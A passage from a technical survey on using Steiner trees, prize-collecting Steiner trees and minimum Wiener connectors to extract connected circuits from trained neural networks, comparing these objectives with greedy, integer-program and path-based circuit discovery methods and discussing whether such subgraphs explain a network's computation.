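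Prizes on hidden units also count the same influence more than once. The three inputs' scores add up to 20, and so do the two hidden units' scores, because the same signals pass through both layers. In a network with ten hidden layers, a strong signal could add a prize in every layer, which would make long routes look more valuable than short ones. Placing prizes only on the inputs avoids this.

Basing prizes on ranks makes them less sensitive to the scale of the scores. *G-Retriever* (2024), which answers questions about graphs whose nodes and edges carry text, ranks nodes by their relevance to the question. The highest-ranked node gets the largest prize, the prize drops by one for each further place, and nodes outside the top k get nothing. A fixed cost per edge controls the size of the result. *Align-GRAG* (2025) uses the same scheme. With ranks, the same edge cost can work for many questions,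 but the size of the differences between scores is lost, so a unit that scores a hundred times as high as the next one gets a prize only one higher.

Biologists have used prizes for longer. *Network-Based Interpretation of Diverse High-Throughput Datasets through the Omics Integrator Software Package* describes software that connects measured changes in proteins and other molecules through a network of known interactions. The objective in such work usually has three adjustable settings: a multiplier on the prizes, a penalty for nodes with many neighbours, and a penalty for each separate tree, since the solution may consist of several. None has an obvious value. *Automating parameter selection to avoid implausible biological pathway models* varied each over 11 values, and a full grid has 1,331 combinations. The penalty on neighbours would be of little use in a fully connected network, where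 all units in a layer have the same number of neighbours.

An omitted input may still be important, however the prizes are set. If every edge costs 2, an input with a prize of 15 at the end of a ten-edge route is left out, because joining it costs 20. Input b stays in with a prize of only 3, because it can share a's route.

### Growing clusters that spend their prizes

The standard approximation algorithm is due to Michel Goemans and David Williamson. It treats each prize as a fund that a unit can spend on connections:

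1. Start with every unit as its own cluster, with its prize as its funds.
2. Let every cluster that has funds left grow, except the one that contains the root. All grow at the same speed. For each unit of growth, a cluster spends 1 from its funds and pays for a length of 1 on every edge that leaves it.
3. When an edge is fully paid for, add it to the solution, merge the clusters at its two ends, and pool their remaining funds.
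4. When a cluster runs out of funds, stop its growth. A neighbour that is still growing may reach it later.
5. When no cluster is growing, keep the tree that contains the root. Remove any stopped cluster that hangs from the rest by a single edge, and repeat until none is left.

In the small network with prizes of 5, 3 and 1, the hidden units have no prizes, so they never grow by themselves. Input c uses up its prize at time 1, when it has grown halfway along its edges. At time 2, a and b have grown the full length of their edges to h1 and h2, and the four units merge into a cluster with 4 of its combined prizes unused. The cluster reaches c at time 3 and o at time 4. If the edge to o comes from h1, and h2 has only one edge in the tree, step 5 removes c and h2. The result is the optimal solution, with a total of 7.

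Ties can lead to a worse result. If b connects to o by way of h1, a and h2, the tree has four edges and the total is 9. The algorithm ignores the direction of edges, so it allows this tree even though b's signal would have to travel backward from h1 into a, another input.

The total growth of all clusters is a lower bound on the optimal cost. For each cluster, the optimal solution either includes an edge leaving it, part of which the cluster's growth covers, or leaves out all its units and forfeits prizes at least as large as its growth. No two clusters cover the same part of an edge, so their growth can be added up without double counting. In the example, a and b grow by 2 each, c grows by 1 and the merged clusters grow by 2. The total is 7, which proves that the first solution is optimal.

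The factor of 2 arises because the nodes of a tree have fewer than two edges each on average. If one treats the clusters at any moment as single nodes, the final solution forms a tree on them. Pruning ensures that all the ends of this tree are growing clusters, except possibly the root, so the stopped clusters that remain have at least two edges each. The growing clusters therefore have fewer than two on average, and the tree costs at most twice what they spend. The spending of the removed clusters covers the forfeited prizes. *2-Approximation for Prize-Collecting Steiner Forest* (Ahmadi, Gholami and colleagues, 2023) gives the exact ratio as 2 − 1/(n − 1) for n nodes, which is 1.8 for the small network.

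A ratio of 2 is a weak guarantee when the prizes are small. In the example it allows any total up to 14, so an algorithm that joined nothing would meet it with a total of 9. The Goemans–Williamson method gives the stronger guarantee that the edge costs plus *twice* the forfeited prizes are at most twice the optimum. Joining nothing would then give 18, which is over the limit of 14.

Hegde, Indyk and Schmidt, in *A Fast, Adaptive Variant of the Goemans-Williamson Scheme*, keep this stronger guarantee and reduce the running time to O(d·m·log n) for m edges, where d is the number of binary digits in each cost and prize. For the 32,491 edges of GPT-2 Small and 20 digits, that is about five million steps if the hidden constant is 1, so an analyst could try hundreds of multipliers.

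### Better ratios, exact answers and several outputs

The first approximation algorithm for the problem had a ratio of 3. Goemans and Williamson reduced it to 2, and a later algorithm to 1.967. *Prize-Collecting Steiner Tree* (2024) lowered it to 1.79. *Prize-Collecting Forest with Submodular Penalties* (Ahmadi, Gholami and colleagues, 2025) still lists that as the latest result.

More recently, *Approximating Prize-Collecting TSP below 1.556* (Li, 2026) improved the approximation ratio from 1.599 to 1.556 for a related problem in which the solution is a round trip instead of a tree. This doesn't give a better ratio for trees, because a round trip can be up to twice as long as the best tree on the same nodes.

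For linking a few inputs with prizes to one output, the exact Dreyfus–Wagner method is a better choice than the Goemans–Williamson approximation. It computes the length of the shortest tree that joins the output to each possible subset of the inputs. The best subset is the one with the smallest sum of tree length and prizes for the inputs left out. For ten inputs, finding it means comparing 1,024 sums. With directed distances, the solution also has a forward path from every chosen input to the output.

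Networks with several outputs lead to the prize-collecting Steiner forest problem, in which each prize belongs to a pair of nodes and is lost if the solution leaves the pair unconnected. (Biologists use the same name for a different objective, which adds a penalty for each tree.) Growing clusters guarantees only an approximation ratio of 3 here, because an amount drawn from a pair's prize may count toward edges that stay in the solution even though the pair ends up unconnected. The objective then includes the lost prize as well as the edges, whose total weight can already be twice the total amount drawn from the prizes.

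In 2023 Ahmadi and colleagues reduced the best ratio from 2.54 to 2 by running such an algorithm repeatedly. After each run, they set to zero the prizes of the pairs that run gave up, then run the algorithm again. When a run gives up no further pairs, they return the lowest-cost solution found. The 1.79 algorithm for trees uses the same general approach.

Their 2025 paper extends the factor of 2 to penalties that overlap, where the penalty for leaving out two things may be less than the sum of their separate penalties. The attribution scores of two edges that carry the same signal can overlap in this way. When two routes back each other up, the penalty for leaving out both is more than the sum, and the result doesn't cover such penalties. Both algorithms also ignore edge direction.

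### Budgets and negative weights

If the analyst wants a circuit of a certain size, setting a budget may be easier than searching for the right multiplier. The budgeted version collects as much prize as possible while keeping the total edge cost within a fixed limit. With a budget of 4 in the small network, the best solution joins a alone, which no multiplier would select. Budgets of 6 and 8 give the other two solutions. When there are only a few inputs, the Dreyfus–Wagner table solves this problem exactly too.

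*Bicriterial Approximation for the Incremental Prize-Collecting Steiner-Tree Problem* (Disser, Griesbach and colleagues, 2024) shows that no single sequence of connections, added as the budget grows, can come close to the optimum for every budget. Such a sequence would let a reader start with the most important connections and add detail. Suppose one input has a prize of 1 and costs 1 to join, while another has a prize of 1,000 and costs 10 by a separate route. A sequence that begins with the first input can't add the second within a budget of 10, and one that begins with the second can't join any input with a budget of 1. Allowing a fixed amount of extra budget makes a good sequence possible, and an extra 1 is enough in this example.

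Budgets are harder to handle in directed graphs. *Approximation Algorithms for Connected Maximum Coverage* (D'Angelo and Delfaraz, 2025) improves the ratio for directed trees to O(√n·log²n/ε²) for n nodes, where the solution may exceed the budget by a factor of 1 + ε. For the 158 nodes of GPT-2 Small, with ε = 1, natural logarithms and a hidden constant of 1, the ratio would be about 320, which guarantees only 1/320 of the best possible prize. If only ten inputs have prizes, joining the most valuable one that the budget allows always collects at least a tenth of the best possible prize.

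In another version, nodes have positive or negative weights, edges have no cost, and the goal is to find the connected subgraph with the largest total weight. When all edges have the same cost, subtracting it from each node's prize turns the original problem into this one without changing the solutions, because a tree has one edge for every node except the root. In the small network, this gives a, b and c weights of 3, 1 and −1, and each hidden unit a weight of −2. Joining a and b gives a total of 2, the largest possible. Joining a alone or all three gives 1.

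Approximation ratios don't carry over between minimizing cost and maximizing total weight. Joining all three inputs has a cost of 8, only 14% above the optimal 7, but gives half the maximum total weight. Negative weights also make the problem as hard as the node-weighted Steiner tree problem, because large positive weights can force every input into the solution, leaving only the hidden units to choose.

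### Terminals that stay disconnected

All the methods above need prizes or weights, and the result depends on them. *To Be Connected, or Not to Be Connected* (Ruchansky, Bonchi and colleagues, 2017) proposes an objective that needs neither. The solution must include every terminal but can have several disconnected pieces, so an irrelevant terminal can stand alone.

The Wiener index can't do this, because two disconnected nodes are infinitely far apart. The new objective uses the reciprocal of the distance, which is zero for such a pair. The inefficiency of a graph H, counting each pair of nodes once, is

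I(H) = Σ (1 − 1/d_H(u, v)).

Pairs of neighbours contribute 0, pairs two steps apart contribute 1/2, and disconnected pairs contribute 1. The minimum inefficiency subgraph is the set of units that includes all terminals and has the smallest total. An average over pairs would not work, because adding well-connected nodes unrelated to the terminals could improve it. For example, adding a separate group of 100 fully connected nodes to three isolated terminals raises average efficiency from 0 to 0.94.

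In the small network, the terminals a, b, c and o have an inefficiency of 6 if nothing connects them. Adding h1 lowers this to 3, and adding h2 as well raises it to 3.5, so the solution is one hidden unit joined to all four terminals. If d is a terminal with a private ten-edge route to o, the total inefficiency is 8 if d is left isolated and about 69 if it is joined.

However, the objective can leave out a terminal even when its route is short. Suppose d connects to o through just one private hidden unit. Joining d then gives a total of 8.9, so the solution still leaves it out, even if d influences the output more than the other three inputs combined.

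Finding the optimum is NP-hard, even in graphs where no two nodes are more than three steps apart. Ruchansky and colleagues start with an approximate minimum Wiener connector and remove non-terminals one at a time, always choosing the one whose removal gives the lowest inefficiency. When only terminals remain, they return the best subgraph seen. On random graphs with 200 nodes, this subgraph was as good as the best one found by trying every set of removals in 99% of cases. That test only considered subgraphs of the same starting connector, so it can't show how close the result is to the true optimum. Starting from two other, larger connectors gave a better result in 11 to 12% of cases and a worse one in 18 to 21%.

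The researchers also compared the method with five others on a network of 638 regions of the human brain, with 18,625 links between regions that tend to be active together. They chose terminals from three groups, one involved in memory and movement, one in emotion, and one in vision. Their method added one region, which joined the memory and movement group and left the other two separate. The added region lies in an area that includes the premotor cortex, which has a role in movement and memory.

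The center-piece, cocktail party and Wiener methods must connect all terminals, and they added many more regions. The fourth method, which looks for a connected subgraph with more terminals than other nodes, could have left some terminals out but joined them all. The fifth, which looks for the paths with the shortest description, found the emotion and vision groups but treated the memory and movement regions as unrelated. This illustrates what the objective is for, but it is only one example, and the researchers chose the terminals because their functions differed.

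In repeated tests on three small graphs, with 20 terminals from several communities, the method added only 0.7 to 1.5 nodes on average. Adding so few nodes keeps pictures of a social network readable, but for a neural network it could mean a solution with almost no hidden units, which would explain little about the computation between input and output.

Edge direction makes this worse. The definition of inefficiency also applies to directed graphs, where each pair counts once in each direction and a direction with no path contributes 1. The four terminals of the small network then have a total inefficiency of 12 with nothing added and 14.5 with h1, so the best solution leaves them all disconnected. Counting each pair only once, in whichever direction has a path, would solve this, because adding h1 would then lower the total from 6 to 4.5.

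### Summaries of recommendations

Pla Karidi and Pitoura (2024), in *Path-based summary explanations for graph recommenders*, tested both ordinary and prize-collecting Steiner trees as explanations for people. They studied systems that recommend films or songs and justify each recommendation with a path in a graph of users, items and facts. A path might run from a user to a film they rated, then to its director, and on to the recommended film. The graph contains the data the recommender uses, and none of its nodes is a neuron or other part of a trained network, so the study doesn't explain a network's internal computation.

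Ten recommendations come with ten paths, which are tedious to read. The researchers replaced them with a summary, which is one connected subgraph that contains the user and all the recommended items. In their example with three films, the paths have 13 edges in total and the summary has six. The researchers also made summaries for a single item recommended to many users, for groups of users and for groups of items.

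The main experiments used a graph of about 20,000 nodes and 1.1 million edges, built from MovieLens 1M film ratings and DBpedia facts. The researchers sampled 200 users and 100 items and took paths of at most three edges from two recommenders, PGPR and CAFE. Some further tests used two recommenders based on language models, PLM-Rec and PEARLM, and a music dataset.

High edge weights are desirable in this graph because they represent high ratings, but a Steiner tree minimises total weight. For the ordinary Steiner trees, the researchers multiplied all weights by −1. This reverses the preference but undermines the algorithm, because going back and forth along a negative-weight edge in an undirected graph lowers the total without limit, so no shortest path exists. The approximation ratio of 2 that they cite holds only if no weight is negative. Subtracting each weight from the largest one would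 have avoided the problem.

For the prize-collecting trees, the researchers ignored the weights because including them made the summaries too large. They gave each terminal a prize of 1 and every other node a prize of 0. These prizes don't create a useful trade-off. If edges cost nothing, leaving out a terminal never helps. If each edge costs 1, a single terminal scores better than any tree that needs extra nodes. The printed pseudocode also adds every node in the graph to the solution and has no pruning step. The experiments are therefore weak evidence about what good prize-collecting trees would look like.

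The study scored the summaries on eight aspects, including the following:

| Measure | Definition | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehensibility | 1 divided by the number of edges | Steiner trees best; prize-collecting trees beat the original paths only for groups of users |
| Diversity | how rarely two edges share a node | Prize-collecting trees best |
| Relevance | total weight of the edges | Original paths best for single users, both kinds of tree better elsewhere |
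| Privacy | share of nodes that are not users | Prize-collecting trees best |
| Running time | seconds per summary | Prize-collecting trees faster, especially for large groups |

Several of these results follow from size alone. A Steiner tree has few edges by design, so it scores well on a measure that counts only edges. Larger subgraphs have more total weight and contain more pairs of edges that share no node. Pla Karidi and Pitoura attribute the high relevance of the prize-collecting trees to their size.

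A test with people is more informative. Thirty students each saw five pairs of explanations, one with the original paths and one with the Steiner summary, and chose the more useful one for making a decision. They chose the summary 78.67% of the time, or in 118 of 150 cases. They also rated comprehensibility as the most useful of seven measures, at 4.52 out of 5, followed by diversity at 4.45. The test did not include prize-collecting trees.

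The students judged the summaries' usefulness but could not check whether a summary reflected the recommender's reasons. In the paper's example pair, the recommender's path to item 2215 runs through a fact labelled u1647. The summary omits u1647 and reaches the item by a different route.

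## Connected subgraphs extracted from trained networks

As of December 2026, no published work appears to compute a Steiner tree, a minimum Wiener connector or a prize-collecting Steiner tree on the units of a trained neural network. In the nearest cases, Ahmed and colleagues trained a network to solve Steiner problems, and Ruchansky and colleagues connected regions of the human brain. *GRASP* (2026) uses Steiner trees to guide a language model, but the nodes are ideas from papers, not parts of the model. It builds graphs from the papers that a literature review must cite, prunes each graph with the factor-2 Steiner algorithm, and gives the result to the model as a plan for its text.

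Some descriptions of circuit discovery resemble a Steiner problem. *Sparse Weight and Edge Circuit Discovery in Transformer-based Acoustic Models* (2026) describes the goal as finding the smallest set of edges that forms a functional path from the input to the final output. If the path did not have to be functional, the smallest set would be the direct route that skips every head and block. However, the method learns a mask that switches edges on or off rather than searching for a minimum-weight connector.

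Other researchers have extracted connected subgraphs from trained networks by rules that resemble these objectives in some ways.

### Backbones of active units

Livanos and Davidson (2024), in *Identification and Uses of Deep Learning Backbones via Pattern Mining*, look for a small set of hidden units that summarises how a network processes a group of inputs. The group might be all the photos of one person that the network recognises, or all the recordings that it misclassifies in the same way. For each input, they multiply the size of each unit's activation by the total size of its weights, and call the highest-ranking units active. They then ask for one set of units per group, called a backbone, with the fewest units in total under four conditions:

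- Every unit in a backbone is active for every input in its group.
- No two backbones share a unit.
- Each backbone has at least one unit in every layer.
- Paths of nonzero weights connect the units of each backbone.

Finding a backbone is closer to the group Steiner tree problem than to the ordinary Steiner tree problem, because a backbone needs only some unit from each layer rather than particular terminals. A group Steiner tree must include at least one node from each of several groups. The backbone does not include the network's inputs and outputs.

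As written, the objective favors backbones that describe very little. The first condition limits which units a backbone may contain but doesn't require it to contain many. The optimum for a single group is therefore one always-active unit per hidden layer, as long as nonzero weights join them. Trained weights are almost never exactly zero, so in a fully connected network any such choice is optimal. With five hidden layers and four always-active units in each, 4^5 = 1,024 backbones tie for the optimum. A unit active for every input of every group qualifies just as well as one specific to the group, provided no other backbone uses it.

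Livanos and Davidson prove that the problem is intractable in general. But the version above is easy for fully connected layers without zero weights, because one can treat each layer separately and match each group to a different unit that is active for the whole group. The difficulty must come from missing connections or from the relaxed version that they use in practice. The relaxed version lets a backbone miss some inputs and share some units with other backbones, because often no suitable set of units is active for an entire group.

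The paper's own algorithm for finding a backbone starts with the units that are active for every input in the group. If these don't include a connected set with a unit in every layer, it lowers the required number of inputs by one and tries again. Once it has such a set, it adds the next most frequent patterns of units until the F-score falls. The F-score balances how many of the backbone's units are active for a typical input against how many of the input's active units the backbone contains. The second part favours larger backbones, so the algorithm does not minimise size, and its results describe more than the literal optimum would.

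The experiments covered sixteen networks that detect birdsong in recordings, recognise the faces of 12 people, or classify handwritten digits. On the birdsong networks, the algorithm took 12 minutes on average, and its backbones eventually covered nearly all inputs, with about 3% overlap between backbones. Livanos and Davidson had to relax the integer program heavily to get any answer within 24 hours, and the relaxed program's backbones covered only 60% of inputs, with 30% overlap. On the face networks, the relaxed program had higher coverage than the algorithm (72% versus 64.5%) but took 30 minutes, while the algorithm took 10.

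The researchers then used backbones to find wrong predictions. They flagged a prediction if the input's active units were unlike those of a typical correct prediction of that class and like those of a typical wrong one. On birdsong, this flagged almost two-thirds of the wrong predictions and only 5% of the correct ones. Because the birdsong task has only two classes, they switched each flagged prediction to the other class. This improved all ten networks and raised median accuracy from 85.2% to 91.3%.

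Using the method to correct the face networks would have lowered their accuracy. It flagged 21.4% of wrong predictions and 12.1% of correct ones. At the networks' median accuracy of 60%, it would flag about nine wrong and seven correct predictions per 100 photos. Finding the right name among 12 is also harder than switching between two answers, and only a third of the corrections worked.

The birdsong result is useful in practice, but it provides little evidence about connectors. Livanos and Davidson did not ablate the units outside a backbone, so the backbone's faithfulness is unknown. They also did not test backbones without the connection requirement, which excludes almost nothing in fully connected layers. An ordinary classifier trained on the same lists of active units might detect the mistakes equally well.

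### Growing a circuit backward from the output

Work on language models usually starts from attribution scores for edges. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, describe a greedy rule for selecting a circuit of n edges:

1. Start with the output as the only selected unit.
2. Among the unselected edges that lead into a selected unit, add the one with the largest absolute score.
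3. Select the unit at the start of that edge.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the circuit has n edges.

Every selected unit then has a path to the output, but some may have no path from an input. In the small network with a limit of three edges, the rule selects the three highest-scoring edges, so h1 again has no incoming edge. Pruning removes h1 and leaves a circuit with two edges and an output of 7. With a limit of four edges, the rule would also select an edge from a or b into h1, which raises the output to 12. Running the rule forward from the inputs would instead leave units with no path to the output.

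The rule is closer to growing a spanning tree than to Dijkstra's shortest-path algorithm, to which Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov compare it, because it uses each edge's own score rather than the total along a path. It can therefore miss a strong route that lies beyond a weak edge. In the earlier example of a unit with forty outgoing edges that score 0.5 each, the rule reaches the unit only after adding every available edge that scores above 0.5. The layer-by-layer pruning in *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* may help, because it can keep enough edges between each pair of layers to account for a given share of the total score between those layers.

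A connected circuit can contain most of the right units and still fail completely. Researchers had worked out by hand a circuit in GPT-2 Small for completing a sentence with the right person's name. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov used a common scoring method to find circuits for the same task. The smallest one that contained at least 90% of the units in the hand-found circuit had a faithfulness of 0%. On a grammar task, another circuit with about 250 edges performed poorly, probably because it was missing one edge, which runs from the input to the first block of neurons.

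### Choosing all the edges at once

Nikankin and colleagues replaced the greedy rule with an integer program that considers the whole circuit together. Their graph has one source, the model's input, and one target, its output. A variable x_e is 1 if edge e is in the circuit and 0 if not, and a(e) is the edge's attribution score. For a limit of k edges, the program maximises

Σ a(e)·x_e, subject to Σ x_e ≤ k.

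The circuit must include the source and target, and it can include an edge only if it includes both of the edge's ends. The two local rules from the introduction require each selected unit between the source and target to have an incoming and an outgoing edge in the circuit, which keeps every unit on a path from source to target. These rules would not be enough in a graph with loops, because three units in a ring could supply one another's incoming and outgoing edges without any link to the rest. Two conditions per unit are enough here, whereas general methods for undirected graphs may need a condition for every way of dividing the units into two groups.

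The program can beat the greedy rule when k is small. Suppose the three inputs of the small network count as a single source. With three edges, the program selects the edge from h1 to o and the edges from a and b into h1, for a total score of 21. All three edges carry a signal, and the output is 10, compared with 7 under the greedy rule.

Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov guessed that finding the best connected circuit exactly is NP-hard. For the version with an edge limit, this can be proved with the same puzzle used in the proof for Steiner trees. The puzzle is to choose from given groups of three so that the chosen groups together contain each of N items exactly once. The corresponding graph has an edge from the source to each group, from each group to its three items, and from each item to the target. Edges into the target score 1 and all others score 0. To score N, a circuit needs N edges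 into the target, at least N edges into the items and at least N/3 edges into the groups. With a limit of 7N/3 edges, a score of N is therefore possible exactly when the puzzle has a solution.

(Finding the smallest circuit that preserves a behaviour is a separate problem, and also intractable. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) partly avoids it by giving every edge a degree of membership instead of choosing a subset.)

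Nikankin and colleagues tested the program on GPT-2 Small and two other small language models, Qwen-2.5 0.5B and Gemma-2 2B. The tasks were completing names, answering multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and answering school science questions. They used a benchmark called MIB, which measures circuits of nine sizes, from 0.1% to 50% of the model, and plots faithfulness against size. It has two summary measures:

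- **CMD** is the area between the curve and the ideal value of 1, so lower is better.
- **CPR** is the area under the curve, so higher is better. It can exceed 1, because a circuit without harmful edges can favour the right answer more strongly than the full model does.

CMD matches faithfulness as defined here more closely than CPR, which measures how well the circuit performs the task. The table gives results on the validation examples. "Filtered" means the greedy rule applied after removing edges whose scores are not consistently positive or negative across ten resampled sets of examples.

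| Model and task | CMD, greedy | CMD, integer program | CPR, greedy | CPR, integer program | CPR, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 0.041 | 0.037 | 2.930 | 2.915 | 3.187 |
| Qwen, names | 0.025 | 0.024 | 2.255 | 2.193 | 2.620 |
| Gemma, names | 0.056 | 0.065 | 5.441 | 5.349 | 5.609 |
| Qwen, colours | 0.140 | 0.135 | 1.242 | 1.384 | 1.255 |
| Gemma, colours | 0.123 | 0.125 | 1.822 | 1.824 | 1.914 |
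| Gemma, science | 0.042 | 0.048 | 1.922 | 1.920 | 1.985 |

By itself, the integer program had a worse CMD than the greedy rule on all three Gemma tasks and a worse CPR in four of the six cases. Nikankin and colleagues report that it found much higher total scores in early experiments, but that the higher totals improved faithfulness little or not at all. They suspect that the attribution scores do not reflect the true importance of the edges.

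The small network shows one way this can happen. With a limit of two edges, the circuit from a through h1 has a total score of 5 + 11 = 16, and the circuit from c through h2 has 7 + 9 = 16. The program scores them equally, but the first outputs 5 and the second outputs 7. The edge from h1 to o scores 11 in the full network because it carries signals from all three inputs. In a circuit that keeps only the input from a, that edge carries 5, but the program still counts it as 11.

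Changing the scores helped more than changing the search. Filtering raised CPR in all six cases without the integer program, but it worsened Qwen's CMD on the names task from 0.025 to 0.285. A different adjustment, which reserves a minimum share of the circuit for edges with positive scores, also used the greedy rule and gave the best CMD for GPT-2 and Qwen on that task, at about 0.022 for both.

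In the final comparison, on separate test examples, the researchers combined the integer program with the reserved share for CMD and with filtering for CPR. Each combination beat the greedy rule in four of six cases. The CMD improvements were all below 5%, while the largest CPR improvement was about 11%. The best reserved share varied between models and tasks, and the integer program became slow as the number of edges grew.

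*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) compared this team's entry with others on hidden test examples. The entry combined all three changes, and its CMD was within 0.01 of a strong baseline's on eight of nine model–task pairs. On the ninth, the colours task with Llama-3.1 8B, the largest model, its CMD was 0.45, compared with 0.14 for the baseline and 0.74 for random selection.

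Mondorf, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Ensemble Strategies for Circuit Localization Methods*, worked on the edge scores instead of the search. Averaging the scores from four methods raised the mean CPR on three model–task pairs from 1.59 to 1.83, while the mean CMD stayed at 0.03. The entry with the integer program had a mean CPR of about 1.55 on the same pairs. This comparison does not isolate the effect of the search, but together with the validation results it suggests that an exact optimiser helps little until the scores improve.

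### Building a circuit from complete paths

MINAR, the toolbox by He and colleagues, builds a circuit in rounds. Each round takes the highest-scoring edge not yet in the circuit and adds the best path from input to output through that edge, so the circuit has no dead ends. A round takes time proportional to the size of the graph, so hundreds of rounds are practical on graphs with tens of thousands of edges. The user sets the number of rounds, and the number of edges in the circuit depends on how much the paths overlap.

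He and colleagues applied it to graph neural networks, which take a graph as input and repeatedly update the numbers at each node using those of its neighbours. (This input graph is separate from the computation graph, whose nodes are the network's neurons.) Their first network learned to compute shortest distances from a starting node. The standard Bellman–Ford algorithm does this by repeatedly updating each node's distance. It adds each neighbour's distance to the length of the connecting edge and takes the smallest sum. The network's two layers correspond to two such updates.

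This is a good test because earlier theory had already established the smallest possible circuit, which has ten edges. MINAR found it among the 18,240 edges of the computation graph. On its own, the circuit had a test error of 0.0545, slightly lower than the full network's 0.0578. Removing it raised the network's error to about 21,871. Four more networks trained from different starting weights had circuits that did the same thing with different neurons.

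The test was also easy, because training penalised large weights and left few weights that mattered. Even scoring edges by the size of their weights led to the same ten edges.

Finding the Steiner tree with the fewest edges would not have recovered this circuit. In each update, the network's design lets a node's current distance bypass the step that reads the neighbours. Suppose the terminals are the starting distance, the edge length and the output, and the edge length counts as one input that both updates read. A directed Steiner tree then needs only seven edges. It sends the starting distance along the bypass in both updates and uses the edge length only in the second. This tree connects all the terminals but can't add the lengths of two successive edges, which a two-step distance requires.

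Another version of the network shows a limit of trees whatever the edge costs. In this version a node was not its own neighbour, so the network had to compare the node's current distance, x, with the best new distance from its neighbours, y. MINAR found a 17-edge circuit that computes

min(x, y) = y − max(0, y − x).

The value y travels along two routes that later rejoin, one direct and one through the unit that computes the correction. A directed Steiner tree can't contain both. Keeping only the direct route would connect y to the output but give the wrong answer whenever x is smaller than y.

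He and colleagues also followed how the ten-edge circuit developed. The full network worked well after about 1,000 passes through the training data, but the circuit they extracted at that point had 73 edges. It shrank to 31 edges by 2,000 passes and to the final ten by 3,000. A small circuit at the end of training therefore doesn't show that the network needed only those edges when it first learned the task.

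The most informative case was a network that also learned a second task, deciding which nodes can be reached from the start. The network had a separate input for this task that marked the starting node, but MINAR found a circuit with 11 of 18,432 edges that didn't use it. The network instead multiplied its internal value for the distance by about −0.29 and added 2.65. Unreachable nodes kept a very large distance, so the result was negative for them. The circuit classified 98.3% of nodes correctly and the full network 100%, so test accuracy alone did not reveal the shortcut.

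A method with fixed terminals could have hidden this. An analyst would naturally have chosen the second task's input as a terminal. Any Steiner tree or Wiener connector would then have included it, suggesting that the network relied on it. A prize-collecting method could have left the input out if the input's prize was low enough.

The largest network had 99,712 edges in its computation graph and performed seven graph tasks, with accuracy ranging from 36% to 98% on larger test graphs. Circuits for tasks that depend on edge lengths overlapped strongly, as did those for three tasks related to depth-first search. Scoring edges by gradients usually gave better circuits than scoring them by weight magnitude. But these case studies don't compare selecting complete paths with the greedy rule or the integer program, only different ways of scoring edges, so they can't show that selecting by paths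 improves faithfulness.

Results from language models are mixed. One entry in the competition that Arad and colleagues describe scored whole paths from input to output by their effect on the model. On the names task, its CMD for GPT-2 was 0.02, among the best results. For Qwen it was 0.57, not far from the 0.72 for random selection.

### How the selection rules compare with connector objectives

The table sets out what each method takes as given, what it optimises and what kind of connection it guarantees.

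| Method | Fixed in advance | Optimised | Connection guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directed Steiner tree | Terminals, root, edge costs | Lowest total edge cost | A forward path from every input terminal to the output |
| Minimum Wiener connector | Terminals | Smallest sum of distances over all pairs | All terminals joined, ignoring direction |
| Prize-collecting Steiner tree | Root, prizes, edge costs | Lowest edge cost plus lost prizes | All selected units joined to the root, ignoring direction |
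| Backbone, as written | Groups of inputs, active units | Fewest units | A connected set with a unit in every layer |
| Greedy backward rule | Output, edge scores, number of edges | Only the next edge | A forward path from every selected unit to the output |
| Integer program | Source, target, edge scores, edge limit | Highest total score | Every selected unit on a path from source to target |
| MINAR | Edge scores, number of rounds | Only the next path | Every selected edge on a path from an input to an output |

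The integer program most resembles the budgeted prize-collecting problem. Its prizes are on edges instead of units, each edge counts as one towards the budget, and a strong edge raises the total even if the circuit is already connected. Approximation ratios for the prize-collecting problem, such as the 1.79 in *Prize-Collecting Steiner Tree*, don't apply because they are for minimisation problems on undirected graphs.

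The same program could solve the directed Steiner tree problem if it forced every chosen input into the solution, connected the source to each of them by a zero-cost edge, removed the edge limit, and minimised positive edge costs instead of maximising scores. The local rules would still ensure that each input has a forward path to the output. The solution would be exact, but the program would still be slow on large graphs and would depend on edge costs that someone has to derive from the model.

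MINAR's circuits are guaranteed to be connected only when the network has a single output, where all the paths meet, although He and colleagues state that the circuits are always connected. With two outputs, a circuit could consist of one path from input a to the first output and another from input b to the second, with no unit in common.

None of these rules limits the distances between selected units, so none closely resembles the Wiener index. The rules for attribution scores also don't require the result to be a tree, and a tree may be too small. The coarse graph of GPT-2 Small has 158 nodes, so a tree in it has at most 157 edges. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov used circuits with 200 to 300 edges for three tasks after checking that they were faithful. Elimadi (2026), in *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*, trained GPT-2 Small further on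 ordinary text and kept the edges with the highest scores for the names task. The smallest tested circuit to reach 85% faithfulness had 1,000 edges, and the smallest to reach 95% had 16,000, almost half the graph. These figures make a faithful tree unlikely for such tasks, but they don't rule it out, because better selection might need fewer edges.

Paths in real circuits may also overlap less than those in a Steiner tree or Wiener connector. *Represented Is Not Computed* (2026) applied a greedy backward search to a transformer whose answer depends on three input quantities, keeping the attention routes whose removal harmed accuracy. The routes common to three training runs were mostly separate for each quantity and came together only at the output. On a network like this, a Steiner tree or Wiener connector could join the three quantities at a hidden unit that the model doesn't use to combine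 them.

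## Whether a connecting subgraph explains the computation

Written out, the argument for reading a cheap connector as an explanation has three premises:

1. The behaviour travels along edges from the chosen inputs to the chosen outputs.
2. An edge's cost measures how little it matters.
3. Costs add, so a subgraph's total cost measures how little the whole subgraph matters.

Even if all three premises were true, it wouldn't quite follow that the connector with the smallest total length is the part of the network that matters for the behaviour. Every edge has a positive length, so minimizing the total leaves out any edge that isn't needed to connect the terminals, however much that edge matters for the behaviour.

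### Units that need more than one signal

Suppose x1 and x2 are inputs that can be 0 or 1, and a hidden unit h computes max(0, x1 + x2 − 1), so it is on only when both inputs are on. It passes the result to the output o. If the terminals are x1 and o, the minimum-cost connector is the path from x1 through h to o. If we run only this path, with x2 set to 0, it outputs 0 for either value of x1. This is true for any positive edge costs, because connecting x1 to o never requires the edge from x2. Keeping the edges with the highest attribution scores would work better here, because all three edges score 1 when both inputs are on, so a cutoff below 1 keeps them all.

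The best defence of the connector, and a fair one, is that it shows only the route by which x1 affects the output. When x2 is held at 1 instead of 0, the path reproduces the network exactly. But the result holds only while x2 is on, and a reader cannot tell that from the tree alone.

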